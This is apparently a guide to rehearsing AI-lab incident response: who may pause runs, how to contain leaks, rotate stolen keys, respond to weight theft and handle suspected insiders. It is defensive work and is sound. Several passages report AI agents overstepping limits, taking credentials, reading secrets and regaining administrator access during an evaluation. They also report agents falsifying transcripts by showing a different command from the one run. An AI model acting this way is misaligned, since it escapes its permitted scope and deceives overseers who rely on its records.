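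| Research | Explains what a run was supposed to do and where copies of the model are | Whether to interrupt weeks of work on a suspicion |
| Alignment | Reads the model's reasoning and actions, and judges what it was trying to do | Whether odd behaviour is a harmless quirk or a reason to stop |
| Legal | Tracks reporting deadlines, preserves evidence, checks contracts | Whether to notify an authority before the facts are settled |
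| Privacy | Establishes whose data the incident exposed | Whether to warn users when the logs can't show if anyone read their data |
| Communications | Writes to staff, users and the press | Whether to speak before the lab knows the cause |
| Government affairs | Briefs agencies and officials | How much to tell a government that may act on a half-finished account |
| Personnel | Deals with employees under suspicion and with exhausted responders | Whether to suspend someone on incomplete evidence |
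| Customer support | Answers users and passes on their reports of new harm | What to tell a customer whose service has just gone down |
| Executives | Approve the costliest steps and free up staff | Whether to withdraw a profitable product |
| Board | Oversees the executives | Whether to overrule executives who want to carry on |

Not all of these people should answer every alert. On 27 June OpenAI needed perhaps three of them, from security, research and alignment, for half an hour. Lawyers and communications staff become essential once outsiders may have been harmed, a point OpenAI reached on 20 July. A lab that calls in thirteen departments for a false alarm risks having most of them ignore the next alert.

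Security and alignment teams most need to practice together, because they have usually worked apart. Security engineers can reconstruct an intrusion from logs, but they may not know what it means when an agent writes that it has "diverged" from its task. Alignment researchers can interpret that reasoning, but it isn't always reliable evidence. METR estimated that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by displaying a different command from the one they had run. An alignment researcher who trusted those transcripts could have reached the wrong conclusion, and would have needed security's independent logs to discover the error. A lab could practice this in a functional exercise by giving the researchers a transcript that conflicts with the network records.

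The researchers who own the run understand it best, so the responders have to hear from them. But these researchers also have the most to lose from a pause, so it would be unwise to let them alone decide whether the alarm is false.

### The incident commander and the deputies

An incident response needs one person in charge, the incident commander, who directs the work and assigns tasks while the incident lasts. The role comes from American firefighting. After agencies struggled to coordinate during a series of fires in California in 1970, fire services developed a common system in which a single commander runs the response, whatever agency she comes from.

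The commander should be calm, know whom to ask and write things down, but does not need to be the most senior person or the best engineer. An engineer who is absorbed in the logs will lose track of what the lawyers are doing. A chief executive is usually a bad choice too, because she has to make the most consequential decisions, speak to the board and perhaps appear in public, and because junior staff may hesitate to give her bad news.

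Fire services also try to limit each supervisor to about five people. A commander who takes reports from every function in the table would have a dozen, a problem that drills with only six people never reveal. She could avoid it by appointing one lead for the technical work (security, infrastructure, research and alignment), one for legal and privacy, and one for everyone who talks to people outside the lab.

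Every role needs a deputy, because no lab can count on its first choice of commander being awake. 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026 all fell on weekends, and the alert on 19 July arrived at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI does not blame the hour for the delay.

If a response needs five particular people and each has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that all five answer in time is 59%. If each has a deputy who is just as reachable, the chance that someone answers for every role rises to 95%. In practice the gain is smaller, because the same holiday or company retreat can make both people unavailable at once. Labs should choose deputies in another time zone where they can.

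A deputy commander needs working permissions, a recent briefing and the same authority as the person she replaces. The simplest way to check that she has them is to start a drill by announcing that the usual commander is on a plane. Long incidents also need deputies because nobody can command for days without sleep. OpenAI's containment lasted at least ten days, from 19 to 29 July. Handing over command is a skill, and teams can practise it by changing the commander halfway through a drill and asking the new one to list the open decisions.

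### A separate communication channel

An intruder who can read the responders' messages knows what they have found and when they plan to act. During the July incident, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI. On 19 July, agents read secrets at OpenAI, including login details for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used either to spy on the responders, but from then on, responders at both companies had a reason not to trust their normal tools.

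Before an incident, a lab needs to set up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on its ordinary accounts. This should include a chat service with separate logins, hosted elsewhere, and a list of phone numbers that people can open when the company network is down. People who improvise a group chat on their personal phones during an incident will leave somebody out, and may break the legal duty to preserve records.

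Employees at AI labs also use AI assistants that can read company chats and documents. If responders suspect a model, or an agent built on it, they should keep any assistant that runs on that model out of the incident channel and shared notes. This is easy to forget, because people will want help summarising a hundred messages.

The commander can test the channel with very little effort by sending a message on it once a quarter, at an awkward hour, and recording who replies within fifteen minutes.

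### People outside the lab

Few internal drills include the kinds of outside parties that were involved in the July incident. That incident involved at least four organisations besides OpenAI: Hugging Face, JFrog (the developer of the software service), the cloud company Modal, where agents took over one customer's application, and a fourth company that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI also brought in outside lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research.

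Cloud providers come first on the contact list because a lab that rents its servers may need the provider's help to freeze a machine or revoke a supplier's key. The provider's emergency contact should be a person or a staffed desk, and the lab should know how it will prove its identity when an intruder may control its email.

Forensic firms reconstruct what an intruder did. A lab should sign a contract with one in advance, since negotiating terms during an incident wastes a day. OpenAI says its lawyers had outside experts, including CrowdStrike, assist them. Companies often bring in experts through their lawyers because this can help keep the findings confidential in a later lawsuit, but the lawyers may then be slow to let engineers share details with other victims.

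OpenAI's experience is most relevant to whether affected companies should take part. OpenAI was already in contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, but it asked the kind of question a customer would ask. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, though OpenAI's report does not give the date of that finding. If Hugging Face had the name by 17 July, a proper comparison of evidence might have revealed the link three days earlier. In a joint exercise, two companies could each hold half of the evidence and practise exchanging it, including the awkward moment when one realises it is the source.

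Authorities include regulators, the police and national cybersecurity agencies. A lab will have to contact some of them to meet the reporting deadlines. Others are worth calling earlier, for example when the lab suspects that a foreign intelligence service is involved. Government affairs staff usually have the contacts, but they may know policy officials rather than the person who takes urgent calls.

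Outsiders don't have to attend every drill. An employee can play the cloud provider, working from what the provider has said it would do. But at least once a year, the lab should call the provider's actual phone number.

### Who may stop a run or withdraw a product?

For serious safety decisions at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group normally advises, executives decide and a board committee oversees them. This procedure suits a planned release, when everyone has weeks to read the evidence, but it would be far too slow for an incident at 5 a.m. on a Sunday.

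The new 30-minute rule for severe alerts instead gives authority to whoever is on call, and OpenAI also lets them end the experiment. If the 19 July alert had counted as severe and paged people immediately, they would have had to pause the experiment by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

That comparison is a little too favorable, because the responders first had to work out what to pause. The alert concerned unusual use of access permissions, and they connected it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is developing a tool to stop evaluations of a given type across the company, which should help. A drill in which the alert doesn't name the run would also help.

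According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a statement OpenAI made in November, research jobs now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Nearly all of the remaining delay is therefore the time people take to give that instruction.

There is a good argument for letting fairly junior people pause a run. Suppose an unnecessary pause wastes $200,000 of computing time, and ignoring a real breakout costs $50 million. If a pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worth making whenever the chance of a real breakout exceeds 0.4%, so an engineer who is 95% sure that the alarm is false should still pause the run. Training can normally resume from the last saved state, so a short pause delays the work but seldom destroys it.

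The main argument against letting engineers pause a run without an executive is that false alarms add up. If engineers stop a run every night, researchers will press for higher thresholds or find ways around the monitors. An intruder who took over an on-call account could also use it to sabotage the lab's work. And a pause doesn't always fully solve the problem. On 19 July, agents in a separate run regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. These are reasons to record every pause, review the thresholds and search for material left behind, but they don't seem strong enough to make an engineer wait for an executive.

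The on-call engineer also has to believe that she won't suffer for stopping a run. A written right to stop one is worth little if the last person who used it got an angry message from a vice president. A lab can test this in an unannounced exercise by having a senior researcher phone the engineer and pressure her to keep the run going.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. The person who approves a restart should know at least what caused the behaviour and who else in the company has seen anything like it. On 7 July, it would have been worth asking who else had seen similar behaviour.

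Withdrawing a product is a different kind of decision, because customers such as hospitals or banks may have built services on the model and could be harmed if it disappears without notice. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a framework for responding to models that prove dangerous after release. It sets out a range of corrections and covers emergency shutdown separately. A lab can often start with something smaller, such as blocking one feature or cutting off a group of accounts. The people on call could be allowed to take these steps for a few hours while an executive decides what else to do.

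A lab might divide the decision rights like this:

| Step | Who may order it alone | Who approves the return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an evaluation | Anyone whom the alert pages | Security and alignment together, after hearing the run's owner |
| Pause a training run | Anyone whom a severe alert pages; otherwise the incident commander | A named executive, on the safety group's advice |
| Revoke a production key | The security engineer on call | Security and the owner of the service |
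| Cut research systems off from the internet | Incident commander | Head of security |
| Block a feature or a group of accounts | Incident commander, for up to four hours | Head of the product, with security and alignment |
| Withdraw a product | A named executive or her deputy | Chief executive, after telling the board |

The details will vary from lab to lab, and the four-hour limit is only an illustration. It matters more that each cell contains a role that someone holds today, and that the executive who can withdraw the product is not the one responsible for its sales. The board should not have to approve an emergency stop, because it can't meet quickly enough, but it should hear about one within hours and have a way to order a stop itself if the executives refuse. A drill for directors could begin with a phone call from a head of security whom the chief executive has just overruled.

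## How should a lab rehearse exposed data, leaked source code and stolen keys?

Once a lab has decided who can order which actions during an incident, it can start rehearsing specific losses. Exposed data, leaked source code and stolen keys are sensible first choices because Anthropic and OpenAI have both had recent cases that a facilitator can base scenarios on. Participants can't easily dismiss a scenario as far-fetched if it recently happened to a competitor.

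### Exposed data

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays outside researchers for finding vulnerabilities. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic bought from other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace Slack messages.

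Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as smaller. It said the researchers spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic said they did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum.

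Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Cathedral's report was still a draft and neither side named the suppliers or the flaws. But the dispute is good material for a drill. If Anthropic is right, a lab can't rely on an intruder's own list of what they saw, even when the intruder is a researcher with permission to look. And if Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity, it presumably missed the rest, at least at first.

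Anthropic then disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and it informed federal officials, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for *The Washington Post*, thought that the problem was hard but that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

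OpenAI had a slower version of the same problem a year earlier. Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, discovered on 9 November 2025 that an intruder had copied some of its customers' data. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the break-in began with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days after the discovery. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day. The dataset included names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, but no conversations or passwords. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and later stopped using it.

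In December OpenAI corrected its notice, which had described the affected people as users of its API, the interface through which developers' programs call a model. The data also covered some ChatGPT users who had written to the help centre or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI says it had identified and notified these people along with everyone else, so the mistake was only in the public description. Such a mistake is easy to make if one team writes the notice while another is still working out who was affected.

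A data drill can open with an alert from the lab's own monitoring, as in the Cathedral case, with a vague message from a supplier, or with a complaint from a user. On 5 November 2026 a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reported on its public bug tracker that it had included their personal email address in requests to websites. The user was now receiving dozens of fraudulent emails a day. Lazzaroni (*Claude Code*, 2026) traces the first such reports to April. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and began to roll out fixes (Claessens, *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, 2026), but tests that developers published on 9 November raised doubts about the first fix.

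Most drills would skip those seven months, because they begin when the incident team already knows about the problem. A lab could instead submit three ordinary-looking complaints to customer support over two weeks and see whether anyone connects them.

A more conventional drill could start with a supplier of sales software writing to the lab's general support address on a Thursday afternoon, saying only that it is looking into "unusual activity". The facilitator then adds four injects.

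| Inject | Decision |
|---|---|
| The supplier won't share its logs until its lawyers agree | Whether to disconnect the supplier now, although the sales team will lose its customer records in the last week of the quarter |
| A researcher claims responsibility and lists 400 records that he opened, but the lab's logs show requests for about 9,000 | Whether to plan for 400 or 9,000, and whether to treat him as a helper or an intruder |
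| An engineer offers to wipe and rebuild the affected server immediately | Whether to make her wait while a colleague copies the logs and the disk |
| The privacy team finds that the table includes people who only ever wrote to customer support | Whether to hold the notices until the list is complete or send them in batches |

Containment should go roughly in this order:

1. Disconnect the supplier. This means cancelling the tokens that let its software read the lab's systems, since blocking employees from logging in to the software leaves those tokens working.
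2. Copy the logs and switch off automatic deletion. A second person should do this at the same time as the disconnection, because data may still be leaving.
3. Look for other ways in, such as accounts that the intruder created.
4. Get the exact dataset from the supplier and match it to people.
5. Notify those people and tell them what to watch for. After the Mixpanel breach OpenAI warned of fraudulent emails, but didn't recommend changing passwords, because the intruder hadn't obtained any.
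6. Reconnect the supplier once the lab has tested the fix itself.

Engineers under pressure tend to neglect to copy the logs, because doing so does nothing to stop the intruder. But a lab may need old records for reasons it can't foresee. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 past evaluation runs, according to Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic couldn't have found them this way if it had deleted the transcripts after a month.

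A lab can score its team most precisely on working out whose data the intruder took. The facilitator can prepare 10,000 fake records that belong to 6,200 fictional people, with duplicates, misspelled addresses and some closed accounts. The privacy team has to turn the records into a mailing list. A reasonable standard is that within four hours the list includes at least 99% of the affected people and almost nobody else, the supplier's old token no longer works, and someone can produce an untouched copy of the logs. A team shouldn't be able to pass by writing to every user, because wrongly telling people that a thief has their data does real harm.

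The drill also needs to cover the supplier. The lab's lawyers could try to find, within ten minutes, the contract clause that sets how soon the supplier must report a breach and hand over the data. If there is no such clause, the lab might wait 16 days.

Some exposures involve few or no customers. In 2023 an intruder reached OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details about its technology. OpenAI told employees that April, but the public found out only in 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it, according to Fortune (2024). In such a case the team has to search the messages for secrets that can still do harm, such as a password somebody pasted into a chat.

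### Leaked source code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. The file was a source map, which lets a reader reconstruct the original source code from a compressed program. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The leaked code was for the program that surrounds the model and did not include the model itself.

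This was Anthropic's second slip in a few days. Fortune (2026) had already reported that the company left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model.

The first alert came from outside Anthropic, when a developer named Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it on X. Others copied the code to GitHub, the main website for sharing software, within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic promptly withdrew the release. By then, users had made more than 40,000 forks, or linked copies, of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

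Anthropic then tried to remove the copies by sending GitHub a copyright notice. The notice named one repository (a project's folder of code) and nearly 100 forks (copies) of it, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on chat.macaw.me. But Anthropic also alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent, so GitHub took down the whole network of about 8,100. Many of these were forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had published so that people could report bugs, and they contained no leaked code.

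Anthropic told TechCrunch that the notice had reached further than intended, TechDefused reports. The company then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag report quoted by APH Networks. Because of one sentence on a legal form, the lab's attempt to limit the damage had briefly shut out developers who had done nothing wrong.

Even an accurately targeted copyright notice would not have recovered the code. Withdrawing a release stops new downloads from the official source, but it doesn't remove the copies on other people's computers, and anyone who has one can publish it again. A notice works on one website at a time, and only if the site's owner cooperates. It also may not cover a rewrite. Botmonster Tech's blog post *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) describes a rewrite in Python and Rust that became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Copyright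 protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it. If the programmers really worked only from a description of what the program does, Anthropic would probably have had little claim.

After a leak, the lab's first job is to withdraw the release, publish a clean one for users to update to, and check whether the code is exposed anywhere else. Axios reported that the debugging file pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Deleting only the release would have left that archive online.

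Next, the lab should look for secrets in the leaked files and replace every one it finds. Programmers often leave passwords and keys in code by accident. In a separate problem, Claude Code saved commands that users had approved, some containing passwords, to a settings file that many users then published. The security company GitGuardian found 31,088 different secrets exposed this way in public repositories, and 5,343 (17%) still worked when it found them, according to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). Deleting the file doesn't remove the secrets, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. Automatic scanners had missed 215 of the secrets, so a person should also read the configuration files.

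Then the lab's security engineers should read the code as an attacker would. Flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post openly hostile to the company, reports that an outside researcher confirmed three flaws in Claude Code shortly after the leak. The flaws could let an attacker slip commands into text that the program passes to the computer's operating system. The timing doesn't prove that the leak led to the discovery, but according to the post, Anthropic's programme for reporting vulnerabilities had closed two of the three reports as merely informational. After a leak, a lab would be wise to reopen every report that staff closed partly because attackers couldn't see the code.

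Competitors read the code too, and in this case they could learn about unreleased features and Anthropic's defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Product managers have to decide whether to change their launch plans, which is mostly a commercial question. The defences are more urgent because some of them may work only while they are secret.

A drill based on this case could begin with a screenshot of a stranger's post. These injects would make it harder:

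- **The archive.** Twenty minutes after the engineers withdraw the release, a reporter asks why the link to the archive still works. They have to decide whether to close one file or the whole storage area, which customers also use for downloads.
- **The unknown key.** A scan finds what looks like a working key. The colleague who created it is on leave, and nobody knows what depends on it. Someone has to decide whether to cancel it anyway.
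- **The legal form.** A lawyer has a notice ready to send that covers 5,000 copies, of which staff have opened 30. She has to decide how many to name.
- **A second incident.** News arrives that attackers have tampered with a code library the lab uses. The incident commander has to decide which engineers to move.

That last inject has a real precedent. On the same day as the Claude Code leak, attackers compromised a popular library, and OpenAI spent the following weeks replacing a key because of it.

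The facilitator hides ten fake keys in the code that "leaked", including three in old versions of files. The team passes if, within two hours, it has found and cancelled all ten, someone outside the company gets an error when trying to open the archive, and a person has looked at every repository on the takedown list. The number of copies online is a poor measure of success because the lab can't control it. The lab should also test its release process separately by trying to publish a dummy package with a source map in it. If the process doesn't block the package, the same leak can happen again.

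### Four kinds of stolen key

"A key has leaked" can describe very different emergencies.

| Kind of key | What a thief can do with it | Who suffers when the lab cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer API key | Use the lab's models at the customer's expense | The customer, whose product stops working |
| Cloud credential | Read stored files, or start and delete servers | The lab's own services that rely on it |
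| Software-signing key | Make a malicious program look like the lab's | People who still have an old version of the app |
| Key that protects model weights | Decrypt a copy of the model | Every server that has to load the model |

Customers' keys can leak without anyone breaking into the lab. OpenCode makes a widely used AI tool for programmers, and its Console service stores keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for teams. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that an intruder had got in the night before through an old system that it was shutting down. The intrusion affected 1.4% of Console users, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). OpenCode emailed the affected users that morning and notified the three labs.

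A lab in that position can cancel all the exposed keys at once, which will make some customers' products fail on a Saturday, or wait for customers to replace the keys themselves while the thief goes on using them. OpenCode linked the theft to a large distillation attack, and someone harvesting a model's outputs has good reason to spread the requests over many keys so that no customer sees an alarming bill. The lab may therefore notice the misuse when customers don't. As a compromise, the lab could immediately put a low spending limit on the exposed keys and announce that they will stop working in 24 hours.

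Poireault also reproduces a checklist for OpenCode's users from the security firm Safeguard. It is mostly good advice, including a final test that each old key produces an error. But the listed order is to create new keys, cancel the old ones, and then update the systems that use the old ones. Anyone who followed it would break their product between the second step and the third. Safeguard adds that every system should have its new key before users remove the last links to the old ones, so it probably meant the update to come before the cancellation, but a tired engineer might not read that far. Rehearsing the steps on a dummy system would reveal the problem in a few minutes.

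OpenAI's case of 31 March involved a key for signing ChatGPT and its other Mac apps, which lets Apple computers confirm who made them. One of OpenAI's automated build jobs downloaded and ran a version of Axios, a code library, that attackers had tampered with. According to *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's analysis suggested that the malware had probably failed to take the certificate, but the company decided to treat it as stolen.

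The order in which OpenAI acted is worth copying, because it blocked the most dangerous use of the key at once and left the most disruptive step until last. It worked with Apple to block notarisation, a check that Apple runs on new apps, for anything signed with the old certificate, so that a fake ChatGPT would trigger a warning on most computers. It also looked for past notarisations it didn't recognise and released new versions of its apps with a new certificate. It was due to cancel the old certificate completely on 8 May, since doing so immediately could have stopped people from installing or first opening the genuine apps. OpenAI said it would bring that date forward if it saw any misuse.

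Five days after that date, OpenAI had to announce another replacement of its signing keys. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) gave Mac users a new deadline of 12 June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials from code repositories they could access. The affected certificates covered iOS, macOS, Windows and Android, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. OpenAI thus replaced signing keys twice in one spring, whereas a lab that expects to do so once a decade may not bother to rehearse it.

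### Why cancelling a key can fail

Many companies have a login system that gives each engineer and program a temporary pass signed with an issuing key, and other systems accept any pass with a valid signature. A lab can cancel a stolen pass, but a thief who has the issuing key can keep making new ones in any employee's name, so cancelling passes won't shut him out. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge passes and read email at US government agencies.

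Replacing the issuing key is not enough if the intruder still controls a machine that uses it. According to the software company Runtime Verification, attackers exploited a badly configured build system at TanStack, which makes popular code libraries, without stealing anyone's password. The system then published their malware under TanStack's name with a valid signature.

Containment therefore has to start with whatever creates the keys:

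1. Remove the intruder from the machines that issue keys or sign software.
2. Replace the issuing key, and make every system reject passes signed with the old one.
3. Replace the ordinary credentials, beginning with those that give access to model weights and user data.
4. Try each old credential and confirm that it fails.
5. Search for anything the thief left behind, such as a new administrator account.

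Cancelling stolen tokens immediately is sometimes a mistake, so responders should read about the malware before they start. Borecraft (2026), a security bulletin, warned that some of the TanStack malware installed a program that watched the victim's GitHub tokens. Responders had to disable this program before they cancelled any tokens, or it could wipe the machine, destroying the victim's work and the evidence of the attack.

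Replacing a stolen key can also take down the lab's own services, because each one needs the new key before the old one stops working. If 40 services use the key and each has a 98% chance of switching over correctly, the chance that all of them do is about 45% (0.98⁴⁰). The usual remedy is to let both keys work for a while, but the thief can also use the old key during that time. How long to allow depends on what the key gives access to. A day may be fine for the lab's marketing statistics, but ten minutes may be too long for the model weights.

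A functional exercise could open at 2 a.m. with an alert that someone has used a storage key from an unfamiliar network. The engineer on call cancels the key. Ten minutes later, the facilitator reports a new session under the same account and watches whether the team suspects that the issuing key was stolen or just cancels the session. When the team replaces the issuing key, customer payments fail because the list of services that depend on it is eight months old. Someone must then choose between leaving payments down and letting the stolen key work again for an hour. If the team is doing well, the facilitator can introduce a bulletin like Borecraft's.

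To judge the result, the facilitator keeps copies of the dummy keys, plus a pass forged with the old issuing key, and tries all of them every minute from outside. The team succeeds only when every attempt fails on every system, regardless of any success message on the revocation page. The lab might aim to reach that point within 30 minutes, with no important service down for more than five.

### If the model weights may be gone

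One more inject can turn the same exercise into the worst case. In it, the network team reports that 400 gigabytes have left the storage system that holds the weights and that the connection is still open.

The team should cut the connection first, because cancelling a key often prevents new sessions but leaves an existing transfer running. If the only way to stop the transfer is to disconnect a whole data centre, which would also take customers' products offline, the incident commander needs to know whether she can order that alone.

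Then the team has to find out what the thief can use. Labs can encrypt stored weights so that a thief needs both the file and the key. If he has only the key, the lab can encrypt the weights again with a new one before he gets to them. If he has only the file, the lab must make sure he never obtains the old key, which may mean destroying every copy of it. If he has both, changing the key doesn't help, because the old key will still decrypt his copy. If the team can't tell from the logs what he took, it is safest to assume he has both.

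Encryption may not help if the thief copied the weights from a server that was running the model, because an ordinary server decrypts the weights to use them. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put two technical remedies among the ten most important priorities in AI security: confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while a program is using it, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for the weights. Both would make theft harder, but a lab would still need to work out how to respond to one.

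A few more injects can force the decisions that remain:

- **The destination.** The data went to storage that the thief rents from a large cloud provider. If somebody reaches the provider quickly, it may be able to freeze the files before he moves them, which is probably the lab's only chance of getting the weights back under control.
- **The missing logs.** The records have a gap of 50 minutes. The team has to decide whether to tell the executives that the weights are gone, and how sure to sound.
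- **The version.** A government official asks whether the thief has the released model or an earlier one without safety training. The earlier one could be more dangerous, because the thief wouldn't have to remove any safeguards.

The lab also has to decide whom to warn about what the model can do, and how to recognise the model if it appears elsewhere. Researchers could prepare to recognise it by recording odd questions that it answers in a distinctive way, then putting the same questions to any suspicious new service.

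In a tabletop exercise, the team does well if after two hours it can state which files were stolen, which version they contained and whether the thief can decrypt them. It should also have evidence for each answer and a list of what it doesn't know. A live exercise can measure how much data gets out before somebody stops the theft. The lab puts a terabyte of random numbers on a protected server and starts copying it to an outside machine.

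At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes about two hours and 13 minutes to copy. A team that cut the connection after 30 minutes would lose roughly 22% of the file, which is probably much less useful to a thief than the whole. At ten gigabits per second, copying the whole file takes 13 minutes, and even the best-drilled team would probably respond too late. An automatic limit of 100 megabits per second on traffic leaving the storage system would increase the copying time to about 22 hours.

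## How should a lab rehearse a suspected insider?

A suspected insider is someone with legitimate access, usually an employee, whom the lab suspects of misusing it. The suspect may belong to the incident response team or sit next to someone who does, so a message in the usual incident channel could warn the suspect. The evidence is also harder to interpret than it is for an outside thief, who has no legitimate reason to open the model weights. An engineer who copies 2,000 files at midnight may be trying to meet a deadline.

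The law limits what a lab may do to a suspected insider. A lab can usually search its own laptops and accounts if its policies say so, but it needs consent to search an employee's phone or private email. In California, it needs everyone's consent to record a confidential interview. Staff who block the door during an interview risk a false imprisonment claim, and a manager who tells the team that their colleague is a thief risks a defamation claim. Many European countries have stricter rules on monitoring employees.

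### Three cases and their legal status

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

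After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The complaint alleges that Alfozan entered on 5 October and looked behind the television (Kanchwala, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI's security staff found his unattended bag that day, with his ID and a second recorder inside. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

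These are allegations. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

Officials have made public claims that go beyond the charge. The FBI's director said the recorder was meant to capture conversations about OpenAI's most advanced technology. Prosecutors also told the court that the Saudi government had first paid for one-way tickets home for Alfozan's wife and child, and that a Saudi military officer later rebooked the tickets. According to 凤凰网's report on the OpenAI case, Alfozan's lawyer replied that the officer is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem.

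On 24 November the magistrate judge who had kept Alfozan in jail agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors had objected to the defence treating an unfinished investigation as complete.

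The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has gone further in court. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the theft counts and later sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

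A court has found that Ding stole trade secrets, but the finding that he committed espionage no longer stands. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

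The 2024 indictment of Ding also describes how Google responded, which is useful for planning a drill. In early December 2023, Google noticed that he had uploaded files to a personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. According to the indictment, he did not mention that he had already uploaded more than 500 other confidential files. Google cut off his access about three weeks later, after he had resigned and the company had learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google then searched older logs and found the earlier uploads.

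The third case is civil. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and that he had later admitted taking files. The next month a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order prevents possible harm while a case continues, and it was not a finding that Li stole anything. To win, xAI would have to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, a lower standard than prosecutors have to meet against Alfozan.

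### A drill for six people

Most of the basic material for a rehearsal already exists. CISA publishes free tabletop packages, including one on insider threats, with a scenario, discussion questions and a template for the after-action report. The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insider cases for more than two decades, publishes the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (seventh edition, 2022). The guide advises organisations to set up a formal insider-threat programme involving several departments, including security, legal and personnel, and to enforce their policies consistently. Both resources are written for organisations in general, so a lab has to add details specific to its model weights, AI agents and researchers.

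Six participants are enough: an investigator, a forensic engineer, an employment lawyer, a personnel manager, the head of building security and an executive who can suspend people. An actor plays the suspect, who should be fictional and should not resemble anyone on the staff, because a rumour that the lab is investigating a real person would do the harm the group is learning to avoid.

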